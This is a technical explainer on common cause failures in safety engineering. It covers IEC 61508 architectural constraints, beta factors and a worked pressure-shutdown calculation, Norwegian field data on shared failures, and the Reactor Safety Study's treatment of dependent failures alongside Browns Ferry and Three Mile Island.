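Engineers can find the minimum in two ways. Route 1H uses two facts about the device. Type A devices are simple, with well-known failure modes and good failure data, as most valves and switches have. Type B covers everything else, including most devices that contain software. The other fact is the safe failure fraction (SFF), the share of failures that either put the equipment into its safe state or trigger a diagnostic alarm:

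SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU)

Here λ_S is the rate of safe failures, λ_DD is the rate of dangerous failures that diagnostics detect, and λ_DU is the rate of dangerous failures that diagnostics do not detect. The table gives the highest SIL allowed for a subsystem of identical devices with a fault tolerance of 0, 1 or 2.

| SFF | Type A: 0 / 1 / 2 | Type B: 0 / 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 / 2 / 3 | Not allowed / SIL 1 / 2 |
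| 60% to 90% | SIL 2 / 3 / 4 | SIL 1 / 2 / 3 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 | SIL 2 / 3 / 4 |
| Above 99% | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 |

Lundteigen applies this to a SIL 2 function that closes the inlet of a tank. The controller is type B with an SFF of 95%, and the valve is type A with 62%, so one of each is enough. The transmitter is type B with 85%, so a single one is allowed only for SIL 1. The designer has to add another transmitter, whatever the calculated PFD.

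A device's SFF can rise without the device becoming less likely to fail when needed. Suppose a type B device has five hidden dangerous failures and five safe failures per million hours. Its SFF is 50%, so the standard does not allow it to be used alone. If a redesign caused 45 more needless shutdowns per million hours and left the rate of hidden dangerous failures unchanged, the SFF would rise to 91% and the device could be used alone in a SIL 2 function.

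Route 2H does not use the SFF but requires much better failure data. SIL 1 functions and low-demand SIL 2 functions need no redundancy. SIL 3 functions and SIL 2 functions with frequent demands must tolerate one fault, and SIL 4 functions must tolerate two. Lundteigen's tank function could therefore keep its single transmitter if the manufacturer could document how the device had performed in similar conditions.

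Exida suggests at least 30 million hours of operation across ten or more applications. A thousand devices would take 3.4 years to accumulate that, and the manufacturer would depend on customers to report failures accurately. By Ladkin's rule, 30 million hours without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10^-7 per hour. An upgrade to the hardware or software could invalidate the data.

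Both routes count how many faults the subsystem can tolerate, whether or not the faults are likely to occur together. Two identical transmitters that share a section of pipe and are calibrated by the same technician have a fault tolerance of one, as do two transmitters that work on different principles and connect to the tank separately. The difference appears only in the beta factor and in the treatment of systematic failures.

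### Systematic capability

Systematic capability is a grade from 1 to 4 for how well a part has been protected against systematic failure. A SIL 3 function normally needs parts with a systematic capability of at least 3.

Manufacturers earn the grade mainly by the way they develop the product. The standard has tables of techniques and marks each as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended at each SIL. Project management, for example, is mandatory at every SIL, but the required effectiveness rises from low at SIL 1 and 2 to medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. For the design of the overall system, engineers must also choose at least one technique from a list that includes simulation, inspection and mathematical proof, so they can reach SIL 4 without a mathematical proof.

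An independent assessor checks samples of this work. Under IEC 61511, a plant must be assessed before it starts up and again during its life, perhaps every five years. An assessor may ask whether redundant inputs are on separate circuit cards, since two transmitters connected to one card would both be useless if the card failed.

In the draft of Part 2, IEC accepts that it is generally impossible to quantify the probability of systematic failures, but it allows a company that has met all the requirements to claim that a function achieves its target failure rate. This is a large assumption, because a company that has followed the SIL 3 procedures may claim a probability of failure on demand below 10^-3 without evidence that systematic failures are that rare. Like level A for aircraft software, the SIL measures the effort put into development, and experts dispute how well a careful development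 process predicts reliability.

### Dividing a function among its parts

A function's sensor, controller and actuator are in series, so their probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) add. For a SIL 2 function, the total has to stay below 10^-2. An engineer might allow 3 × 10^-3 for the sensor, 1 × 10^-3 for the controller and 5 × 10^-3 for the actuator, which leaves a small margin. If each of the three had a PFD of 5 × 10^-3, they would all be in the SIL 2 range, but the total would be 1.5 × 10^-2 and the function would reach only SIL 1.

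Several functions often share one controller. According to Rausand, the whole system must then meet the highest SIL among them, unless the functions are sufficiently independent. Without that independence, a fault in a SIL 1 function could stop a SIL 3 function on the same controller.

Engineers can reach a higher level with lower-grade equipment by using parts in parallel, but the standard treats hardware and systematic faults in such arrangements very differently. For hardware under Route 1H, engineers take the SIL of the best channel and add one level for each fault the arrangement can tolerate. In Lundteigen's example, three channels of type B devices individually qualify for SIL 1, SIL 1 and SIL 2. Any one of them can do the job, so the arrangement tolerates two faults and its hardware qualifies for SIL 4.

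Combining elements can raise systematic capability by one level at most. Part 2 of the 2010 edition allows two elements of systematic capability N to count together as N + 1 if they are sufficiently independent and it would take a systematic fault in each of them to defeat the function. Two different controllers of capability 2 could therefore serve in a SIL 3 function. Engineers have to support the claim of independence with a common cause failure analysis, and two copies of the same controller running the same program would normally get no increase. The rule may be used only once, so engineers can't combine four elements of capability 2 into two pairs of capability 3 and then count the pairs as capability 4.

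Systematic capability has no official failure probability, but assuming one shows how cautious this rule is. Suppose that capability 2 meant a failure probability of 10^-2. Two fully independent elements would both fail with a probability of 10^-4, which would justify a rise of two levels, but the rule allows only one, to 10^-3. The beta factor formula gives almost the same result, 1.1 × 10^-3, if one failure in ten affects both elements. Under this assumption, even elements that have passed an independence analysis get about as much credit as hardware with a β of 10%, the top of Lundteigen's typical range.

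ISO 26262, which covers electronic systems in cars, has looser rules for dividing requirements than IEC 61508. It grades requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers may divide an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements that each meet ASIL B. They write each new requirement as ASIL B(D), with the original level in brackets. They may also choose C(D) with A(D), or leave one element at D and give the other no safety grade. If A to D are numbered 1 to 4, the grades in each of the first two options add up to 4. Engineers may also divide a requirement more than once, so that C(D) becomes B(D) and A(D).

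Adding grades in this way resembles multiplying independent probabilities. If each grade stood for a factor of ten, two B elements would get the full credit for independence that IEC 61508 withholds. The comparison is loose, because ASILs do not correspond to regular factors of ten. ISO 26262 also keeps the ASIL D numerical target for random hardware failures and requires engineers to integrate the two elements to ASIL D standards. Splitting the requirement mostly lets them develop each element less rigorously. The analysis of dependent failures is therefore very important, because two ASIL B development processes could both miss a mistake in the shared specification that a single ASIL D process would be more likely to catch.

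### The third edition

The IEC has been revising the standard for several years. Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, reported that national committees had received a first full draft for comment and predicted that parts of it would make some people very unhappy. A draft for voting followed in February 2025. IEC (2026) lists the new Part 2 as still in development and gives 13 November 2026 as the date the latest round of voting closed for both Part 1 and Part 2. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until the new edition is published, the 2010 edition remains current.

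The new edition keeps separate SIL tables for PFD and PFH. People often confuse the SIL that a function requires with the systematic capability that its parts achieve, and the new edition clarifies the difference. It also clarifies how artificial intelligence fits within its scope.

The most relevant change is a new Annex E in Part 2, which contains requirements on common cause failures. The 2010 edition already requires engineers to allow for shared causes, but its 37-question checklist for choosing a beta factor is in Part 6, which is only guidance. The 2025 draft of Annex E sets out a method for analysing the system's architecture, how common cause failures spread through it and what might start them. An analyst who follows it should have to look for the blocked flare pipe in the tank example, not just choose a percentage to represent it. The draft's list of possible initiating causes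 is explicitly non-exhaustive, so the analyst still has to think of any that are missing.

A related change in the draft of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), is a mandatory annex that sets minimum levels of independence for the people who carry out verification, validation, audit and assessment. Checkers can make the same mistaken assumption as designers, particularly if both work for the same manager or learned the process from the same documents, just as two transmitters can share a bad calibration.

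## A worked example: a high-pressure shutdown system under IEC 61508

Many process plants have a safety function that shuts off the flow before rising pressure can burst a pipe or vessel. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) calculates how likely one such function is to fail when needed. Three transmitters measure the pressure, a logic solver (a computer built for safety functions) checks whether it is too high, and two valves close if it is.

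Two of the three transmitters must report high pressure before the system acts, an arrangement called "two out of three", or 2oo3. One faulty transmitter therefore cannot prevent a shutdown or cause a needless one. Either valve can stop the flow alone, so the valves are "one out of two", or 1oo2. The logic solver has three input modules (2oo3), two processors (1oo2) and two output modules (1oo2).

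### Failure rates and formulas

Diagnostics detect some dangerous failures at once and raise an alarm. The others stay hidden until the yearly test. The example uses these figures, with rates per million hours:

| Part | Detected (λ_DD) | Hidden (λ_DU) | β for hidden failures | β_D for detected failures | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure transmitter | 0.80 | 0.50 | 10% | 10% | 8 hours |
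| Input module | 0.886 | 0.0071 | 2% | 1% | 8 hours |
| Processor | 1.28 | 0.0049 | 2% | 1% | 8 hours |
| Output module | 0.861 | 0.0068 | 2% | 1% | 8 hours |
| Valve, with its solenoid | 0.40 | 2.10 | 10% | 10% | 120 hours |

The failure rates for transmitters and valves come from a data handbook by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, and those for the logic solver come from manufacturers' certificates. At 2.1 hidden dangerous failures per million hours, a valve fails this way about once in 54 years.

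The formulas, from Part 6 of IEC 61508, start with two average down times:

t_CE = (λ_DU/λ_D)(T1/2 + MRT) + (λ_DD/λ_D) MTTR

t_GE = (λ_DU/λ_D)(T1/3 + MRT) + (λ_DD/λ_D) MTTR

Here λ_D is the sum of λ_DD and λ_DU, and T1 is the time between tests, 8,760 hours. MTTR is the mean time to restore a part after an alarm, and MRT is the mean time to repair a part after a test reveals a failure. Setting both equal to the repair time in the table reproduces the Association's results.

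The first down time, t_CE, applies to a single channel. It contains T1/2 because a hidden failure begins, on average, halfway between two tests. The second, t_GE, applies to the redundant group. It contains T1/3 because, if two channels fail at random moments between the same two tests, both are down for an average of one third of the interval.

For a 1oo2 arrangement, the average probability of failure on demand is

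PFD = 2[(1 − β_D)λ_DD + (1 − β)λ_DU]² t_CE t_GE + β_D λ_DD MTTR + β λ_DU (T1/2 + MRT)

The first term covers independent failures, and the 2 is there because either channel may fail first. Three transmitters form three pairs, so the 2oo3 formula has a 6 in place of the 2 and is otherwise the same. The last two terms cover shared failures, first the detected ones and then the hidden ones. (The Association's slides print λ_DU twice inside the square brackets. The first should be λ_DD, as here, which reproduces the published figures.)

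For the valves, t_CE is 3,799 hours and t_GE is 2,573 hours, which gives:

- Independent failures: 2 × (0.9 × 2.5 × 10^-6)² × 3,799 × 2,573 = 9.9 × 10^-5
- Shared, detected: 0.1 × 4 × 10^-7 × 120 = 4.8 × 10^-6
- Shared, hidden: 0.1 × 2.1 × 10^-6 × 4,500 = 9.45 × 10^-4

The same steps for the other parts give the PFD of the whole function:

| Subsystem | Independent failures | Shared failures | PFD |
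|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitters | 1.6 × 10^-5 | 2.20 × 10^-4 | 2.36 × 10^-4 |
| Logic solver | 1 × 10^-8 | 1.9 × 10^-6 | 1.9 × 10^-6 |
| Valves | 9.9 × 10^-5 | 9.50 × 10^-4 | 1.05 × 10^-3 |
| **Total** | **1.15 × 10^-4** | **1.17 × 10^-3** | **1.29 × 10^-3** |

The function therefore reduces risk by a factor of 1/PFD, or 777, which is in the SIL 2 range. Shared failures account for 91% of the total PFD. A single valve would have a PFD of 9.5 × 10^-3, and adding the second reduces the valve subsystem's PFD by a factor of about nine. If the valves failed independently, the factor would be 78.

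The logic solver's figure looks too low. It is a fifth of 10^-5, the lower limit of the SIL table, and it relies on certificates that normally leave out systematic faults. According to the Finnish research centre VTT, analysts typically set β to 1 for identical software modules that do the same job. A programming fault that blocked one shutdown in 1,000 would raise the whole function's PFD from 1.3 × 10^-3 to 2.3 × 10^-3.

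### Changing the beta factor

The next table varies β and β_D together for the transmitters and valves and leaves the logic solver as it was.

| β | Transmitters | Valves | Whole function | Risk reduction | SIL range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 × 10^-5 | 1.2 × 10^-4 | 1.4 × 10^-4 | 6,970 | 3 |
| 1% | 4.1 × 10^-5 | 2.1 × 10^-4 | 2.6 × 10^-4 | 3,880 | 3 |
| 5% | 1.3 × 10^-4 | 5.9 × 10^-4 | 7.1 × 10^-4 | 1,400 | 3 |
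| 10% | 2.4 × 10^-4 | 1.05 × 10^-3 | 1.29 × 10^-3 | 777 | 2 |
| 20% | 4.5 × 10^-4 | 2.0 × 10^-3 | 2.4 × 10^-3 | 411 | 2 |

The PFD moves from the SIL 3 range to the SIL 2 range when β rises above about 7.5%. An engineer who needed SIL 3 could claim it by arguing for a β of 5% instead of 10%, without changing any equipment.

The minimum redundancy rules may prevent this. The transmitters also have 0.5 safe failures per million hours, so their safe failure fraction is 72%. If they count as type B devices, Route 1H limits a 2oo3 group to SIL 2 because the group can tolerate only one fault. The engineer would then have to use Route 2H, which has stricter requirements for failure data.

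The basic β is defined for a pair of channels. A 2oo3 group fails when any two of its three members fail, which makes it more exposed to shared causes than a pair, so Part 6 multiplies β by 1.5. With β at 15% for the transmitters, the Association's risk reduction drops from 777 to 717.

### Tests that miss some failures

So far the yearly test has found every hidden failure. The Association estimates how many a real test would find by comparing its steps with the ways in which valves are known to fail:

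| Type of valve failure | Share of failures | Does the yearly test cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to close | 32% | Yes, staff operate the valve |
| Structural defect | 24% | Yes, staff inspect and operate it |
| Leaks when closed | 15% | No, there is no leak test |
| Closes too slowly | 11% | Yes, staff time it |
| Other | 18% | Assumed, by visual inspection |

This gives the test a coverage of 85%. The other 15% of hidden failures remain until someone replaces the valve or restores it to as-new condition. I assume this happens every ten years, which reproduces the Association's figures. The average hidden failure then lasts 0.85 × 4,500 + 0.15 × 43,920 = 10,413 hours, compared with 4,500 hours if the test were perfect. The 15% of failures that the test misses account for 63% of the down time.

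With coverage of 90% for the transmitters and 98% for the logic solver, and with the 1.5 multiplier still applied, the function's PFD rises to 3.39 × 10^-3 and its risk reduction falls to 295. That is still SIL 2, but well under half of the original 777. The 85% coverage figure also depends on a visual inspection finding all of the "other" failures. If it found none, coverage would be 67% and the risk reduction about 170.

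### Where a beta factor comes from

Annex D of Part 6 contains the checklist for choosing β. IEC (2010) describes it as a method for hardware-related common cause failures, so it does not cover a program shared by two processors. Its 37 questions fall into eight groups:

- physical separation
- diversity and redundancy
- complexity and maturity of the design
- analysis and feedback of failure data
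- procedures and the human interface
- competence, training and safety culture
- control of the environment
- environmental testing

The questions include whether the channels' signal cables follow separate routes everywhere and whether the designers have been trained in the causes of common cause failure. Each question carries two scores, X and Y, which allow for the effect of diagnostic tests. The engineer adds up the scores for every "yes" and looks up the total in a table, which gives a lower β for better defences. β can range from 0.5% to 5% for a logic solver and from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves.

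These numbers are based on judgement. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) argues that questions can't be added consistently because the scores are unexplained. It proposes 33 more questions and a maximum β of 10% where safety culture is strong, 20% where it is moderate and 30% where it is poor. Those limits are also judgements, but they at least allow a badly run plant to have a β above 10%.

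The table is also coarse. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) points out that an engineer usually has to improve the answers to several questions before β changes, so separating two components better may not lower it. The 61508 Association says engineers typically use the most conservative value without a proper evaluation. For sensors and valves that value is 10%, which is lower than any of the averages Hauge and colleagues propose from field data.

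### Twelve thousand maintenance notifications

Until that study, the β values in SINTEF's handbooks came mostly from expert judgement and the nuclear industry. Hauge and colleagues, who included Lundteigen, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas facilities, on land and offshore, covering three to four years at each. They went through the notifications with each facility's specialists in meetings of three to five days. Together they classified every failure as safe, dangerous but detected, or dangerous and hidden, then looked for hidden failures of similar equipment that had the same root cause and were discovered at about the same time, usually in the same test.

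The value of β calculated from these counts depends on the method. Among 346 level transmitters there were 54 hidden dangerous failures, of which 41 were single and 13 belonged to three shared events that disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%. Treating each event as the loss of one pair gives 6 out of 47, or 13%. A third estimate is the chance that, if one transmitter has failed, a given other transmitter in its group has failed too. The records did not show which transmitters worked together, so the researchers assumed groups of nine, the size of the largest event, and got 18%. They chose 15% for all process transmitters.

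| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Of these, in shared events | β from the study | β in SINTEF's 2013 handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Pressure relief valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

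All of the new values are at least twice the old ones. Putting them into the shutdown example changes its SIL range. With the 2013 values of 6% for transmitters and 5% for valves, the PFD is 7.4 × 10^-4, which is in the SIL 3 range. With 15% and 12%, it is 1.6 × 10^-3, which is SIL 2. (This treats the example's valves as ordinary shutdown valves and leaves out the multiplier for 2oo3 voting.)

Many of the shared causes were design mistakes. Nineteen shutdown valves closed too slowly because their hydraulic connections were badly designed, and eleven others were designed to open on failure but were installed where valves needed to close. Nine of the 13 level transmitters in shared events used a measuring principle that did not suit the application. Maintenance caused other events. For example, someone had reversed the measuring range of three pressure transmitters. Some events had environmental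 causes, such as temperature changes that altered the thickness of hydraulic oil and slowed six valves. For shutdown valves, the researchers attribute 45% of the problem to design, 35% to operation and maintenance, and 20% to the environment. These shares include a subjective weighting of failures that could have spread but did not.

In one case, all ten riser valves that isolate a facility from its pipelines closed properly at normal pressure, so they would have passed a test at that pressure. They would not have closed at low pressure, when the plant would need them to. In another case, six fire dampers on the same air inlet failed a test. Nobody investigated the cause further, and the same six failed again two years later. The researchers found that staff sometimes ran a slow valve several times until it worked and then put it back into service.

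The averages are rough. They rest on 55 shared events, only four of which involved pressure transmitters. For shutdown valves, β ranged from 5% at one facility to 40% at another, and some facilities had no shared failures in certain equipment groups. The researchers also adjusted the results by judgement, choosing 20% for fire dampers although their preferred estimate was 37%.

The counting rules could bias β in either direction. The study counted two valves as a shared failure even if they belonged to different safety functions, which probably overstates β for a redundant pair. But it left out failures with the same cause that appeared in different test intervals, and many notifications contained little information about why a part had failed. The study gives no β for logic solvers because the plants did not label them separately in their records.

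Hauge and colleagues suggest starting from the average β for each type of equipment and adjusting it with a checklist based on the failures they found. Each cause has a weight, which the engineer multiplies by 3 if the plant has no defence against it, by 1 for an average defence, and by as little as 0.1 for a defence with a documented strong effect. In their example for shutdown valves, the weighted total is 0.79, which lowers β from 12% to 9.5%. A plant with no defences would have a β of 36%, far above the 10% maximum in Annex D.

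They also compare the uncertainty in β and the failure rates with the uncertainty in the formulas. In SINTEF's experience, switching calculation methods usually changes the result by a few percent, and occasionally by 30% to 40%. Failure data for the same equipment can differ by a factor of ten or more, especially between manufacturers' certificates and field records.

SINTEF has since collected far more data on individual failures. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), the latest edition of its handbook, draws on 54 facilities and more than three billion hours of operation for equipment above the seabed. Its rate of hidden dangerous failures for pressure transmitters is 0.48 per million hours, almost the same as the 0.50 in the shutdown example. The handbook's updated β values, however, are based on the same review of 12,000 notifications. The β for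 level transmitters is 10%, between the old 6% and the study's 15%. The handbook's multiplier for 2oo3 voting is 2, compared with 1.5 in IEC 61508.

Ottermo and colleagues removed ten common cause or repeated failures of level transmitters from the count at two of the facilities. An analyst who multiplies the resulting failure rate by β to estimate the rate of common cause failures is therefore starting from a total that already excludes some of them.

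## The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at about one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

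In 1972 the commission began a project to calculate it. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the work, which took three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor regulation in 1975, completed the project and published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

The Reactor Safety Study came out more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, although people sometimes say PRA began after the accident. The study's event trees and fault trees used methods that the Defense Department and NASA had developed over the previous decade. The NRC describes the study as the first full-scope use of PRA. The accident persuaded regulators and power companies to take existing methods more seriously.

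### The estimate for a core melt

A reactor still produces some heat after its chain reaction stops, because radioactive fragments in the fuel continue to decay. If every means of cooling fails, the fuel melts. The study's event trees started with either a loss of coolant, such as from a burst pipe, or a "transient", meaning any other disturbance that requires the reactor to shut down.

The NRC added up the probabilities of the sequences that ended in a melted core and estimated a total of about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 5 × 10^-5. For the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980, this meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. It stated an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

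American power reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By Ladkin's rule, that record could show only that the rate was below 1.5% per year, a limit 300 times the estimate. Almost all the evidence for the estimate therefore came from the calculation.

### Between full independence and full dependence

The analysts included some shared causes of failure in the trees, such as the loss of electric power or a maintenance mistake that disabled several valves. For other dependent failures, they often calculated lower and upper bounds on the joint probability.

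If two pumps each fail to start with a probability of 10^-3, the probability that both fail is between 10^-6 (full independence) and 10^-3 (full dependence). The analysts first checked whether using the upper bound would change the result for the whole system. It often made little difference, because single parts could already disable the system about as often.

Where the gap between the two bounds did matter and the analysts had nothing better, they could use the geometric mean, the square root of the bounds' product. For the pumps this is 3.2 × 10^-5, equivalent to a beta factor of about 3%. For any two identical parts with failure probability p, the implied beta factor is √p, so it falls to 1% at 10^-4 and 0.1% at 10^-6. Nothing in the method justifies this pattern. More reliable parts may well have a higher beta factor, because manufacturers can eliminate random failures and leave the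 shared ones.

The analysts also used the method to estimate the chance that three adjacent control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail in a boiling-water reactor. If each rod fails with a probability of 10^-4 and the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 10^-12, which is the lower bound. For the upper bound, the analysts assumed that one rod failure in 100 would affect all three, which gives 10^-6. The geometric mean of the two bounds is 10^-9.

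Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the lower bound absurd and saw no reason to think the true value lay midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary average of the bounds is 5 × 10^-7, which is 500 times the logarithmic midpoint.

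The geometric mean also understates the expected frequency of accidents, which depends on the mean of the distribution. The analysts assumed a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), and the geometric mean is its median. If the two bounds enclose the middle 90% of the distribution, its mean is about 7 × 10^-6, higher than the upper bound.

Lewis and colleagues preferred operating experience. During a test at a German reactor of American design, staff had found the entire shutdown system inoperable. One such failure in 659 reactor-years, with monthly tests, suggests that the system would fail on about 6 × 10^-5 of demands, four to five times the study's estimate.

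The analysts also examined drawings and visited a plant to look for single events that could damage several systems. They considered a vehicle crashing into a water tank and a broken flywheel puncturing a cooling pipe, and concluded that such shared causes generally had little effect on the total. They put the chance that debris from a burst pipe would block the emergency cooling water's return path at one in a million. In 1992, escaping steam at the Barsebäck plant in Sweden tore off insulation, which clogged strainers in a little over an hour. Regulators in several countries then required plants to install larger strainers.

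This search went further than most work of its time. Rubel (1976), at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, saw little evidence of anyone seriously trying to use formal methods even to identify common cause failures in reactors.

### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to foam sealant while using a candle to look for air leaks around cables. The fire damaged the cables of several safety systems that should have been independent. According to Lewis and colleagues, the plant had violated rules for keeping such cables apart.

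After five and a half hours, the operators lost control of the last of the reactor's 11 relief valves and could no longer keep the pressure low. The only remaining water came from a pump intended for the control rods, which was too small to keep the core covered for long. Staff repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely. Lewis and colleagues criticised the delay in using water on the fire, but credited the staff's improvisation with saving the reactor.

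The final version of the study came out seven months later, but it did not present fire as an important cause of accidents. An appendix calculated a 1 in 300 chance that the Browns Ferry fire would have melted the core. Part of that calculation treated the failure time of the last four relief valves as random, with an average of five and a half hours. This gave a 63% chance that they would have failed before then, when the core was producing more heat.

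The four valves had failed because they shared a tank of compressed air, which ran out after frequent use. Lewis and colleagues compared the calculation to seeing a car travel 250 miles on a full tank and concluding that it had a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one. Analysts who had traced the air supply would have found what made all four valves fail together.

### What the Lewis review and the NRC faulted

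The NRC had set up the Lewis group in 1977 after Congressman Morris Udall questioned the study, particularly its executive summary. The group included critics and defenders of the study. NRC chairman Hendrie (1979) sent Congress the commission's response on 18 January 1979.

| Subject | Lewis review, September 1978 | NRC statement, January 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Accident probabilities | They might be too high or too low, and their uncertainty was greatly understated. | The estimate of overall risk was not reliable. |
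| Executive summary | It described the report poorly and played down the consequences and uncertainties. | The NRC withdrew any past endorsement. |
| Peer review | It was inadequate, partly because the calculations were so hard to follow. | The NRC agreed and promised to correct this. |
| Fault trees and event trees | The method was sound and deserved wider use. | The NRC supported wider use where data were adequate. |

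The executive summary put a person's annual chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion, compared with one in two million for lightning. The comparison gave readers little idea of how uncertain the reactor figure was. Lewis and colleagues were sure that a factor of five understated the uncertainty, because the study had sparse data, used poor statistics and could not quantify common cause failures. They were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as the study concluded.

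But they also found errors that overstated the risk. The analysts had often used cautious regulatory assumptions and had given little credit for operators' ability to improvise, as the staff at Browns Ferry did. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which defended earlier reviews by the power companies' research institute, argued that the study's figures were at most four times too low and probably too high.

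The NRC still allowed its staff to use PRA to compare designs or rank possible accidents. It told them not to use PRA to state the absolute failure probability of a system without adequate data, and not to use the study's probabilities as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

Lewis and colleagues also complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the study's finding that transients, small leaks and human errors were major contributors to risk. This complaint became more important ten weeks after the NRC's statement, when the Three Mile Island accident occurred.

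### The accident at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Because the steam generators remove heat from the reactor's own cooling water, the temperature and pressure of that water rose. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but its fuel still needed cooling.

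| Time after the pumps stopped | What happened | Dependence on other failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as designed. | The loss of feedwater caused the demand on the valve. |
| 13 seconds | The valve should have closed but stuck open, and coolant escaped. | The fault was probably in the valve itself. |
| Also 13 seconds | A control-room light went out, as if the valve had closed. | The light followed the electrical command and did not detect the valve's position. |
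| Under a minute | Emergency feedwater pumps were running, but a closed block valve in each line stopped the water. | Staff had probably left both valves closed after the same test two days earlier. |
| 2 to 5 minutes | High-pressure injection started automatically, and the operators cut it back. | The leak had produced a misleading water-level reading. |
| 73 to 100 minutes | Operators stopped the main coolant pumps, which were vibrating badly. | Steam created by the leak was causing the vibration. |
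| 2 hours 22 minutes | Staff closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. | None |

The two closed block valves were the clearest common cause failure. An operator found and opened them after eight minutes. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the delay did not significantly affect the outcome, though it distracted the operators.

The stuck relief valve did much more harm. As the pressure fell, some of the remaining coolant boiled, and steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, the tank that controls the system's pressure. The operators read the water level there and had no instrument that directly measured the level in the reactor. Their training had emphasised the danger of filling the pressurizer completely, so they shut down one injection pump and reduced the flow from the other. Having two pumps did not protect against this mistake, because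 the operators controlled both according to their understanding of the same reading.

The crew had other evidence of a leak, including a high temperature in the pipe beyond the relief valve. But the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, so they were used to high readings there, which made the temperature a less reliable sign of the larger leak.

The core was partly uncovered before staff closed the backup valve, and about half of it melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

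### What the study had foreseen

The study's event trees for transients included a relief valve that opened and failed to close. The analysts also recognised that staff could leave redundant valves in the wrong position. One of their examples of a common cause failure was a maintenance error that disabled three motor-operated valves. They expected most core melts to cause few or no deaths outside the plant.

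The Reactor Safety Study did not anticipate that operators would misunderstand an accident and turn down emergency cooling that was working. The human errors in its calculations were mostly omissions, such as forgetting to reopen a valve or failing to start a pump. Lewis and colleagues had focused on the possibility that operators would do better than the study assumed, as they had at Browns Ferry, but the operators at Three Mile Island did worse.

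Another weakness was that the study examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to about 100. Neither was of the Babcock & Wilcox design used at Three Mile Island, whose steam generators hold less water and boil dry sooner after a loss of feedwater.

An almost identical sequence had already occurred on 24 September 1977 at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, Davis-Besse in Ohio. A relief valve stuck open after a loss of feedwater, the pressurizer level rose, and operators cut back the injection. They recognised the leak after about 20 minutes and closed a backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, so there was less heat to remove, and the core was not damaged.

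Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in early 1978 that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. He recommended new instructions for operators, but the company did not send the instructions to Three Mile Island before the accident. A calculation that used Davis-Besse as evidence would have assigned a high probability to operators repeating the mistake.

The accident was evidence that the study's total was too low, but one accident could not prove this or show by how much. American reactors had accumulated about 430 reactor-years by the end of 1979. At the study's estimate of 5 × 10^-5 core melts per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 2%. At the top of the stated uncertainty range, it was about 10%.

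### Estimating risk from near misses

Lewis and colleagues had urged the NRC to analyse warning events in the same way as the study's accident sequences. After Three Mile Island, the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme at Oak Ridge to do this. A precursor is an event that includes part of a sequence leading to core damage.

The analysts place each event in an event tree, assign a probability of 1 to the failures that occurred, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. Suppose a plant loses its normal feedwater and its emergency feedwater is unavailable. If the last method of cooling fails one time in 100, the event has a conditional core damage probability of 10^-2. Adding these probabilities for all events and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives a rough estimate of core damage frequency.

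The programme's first report, which Joseph Minarick and Christine Kukielka published in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979. They identified 169 precursors among about 19,400 event reports and estimated a core damage frequency of 1.7 × 10^-3 to 4.5 × 10^-3 per reactor-year, 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, replied that the estimate was about 30 times too high, partly because it gave too little credit to other equipment and to recovery by operators.

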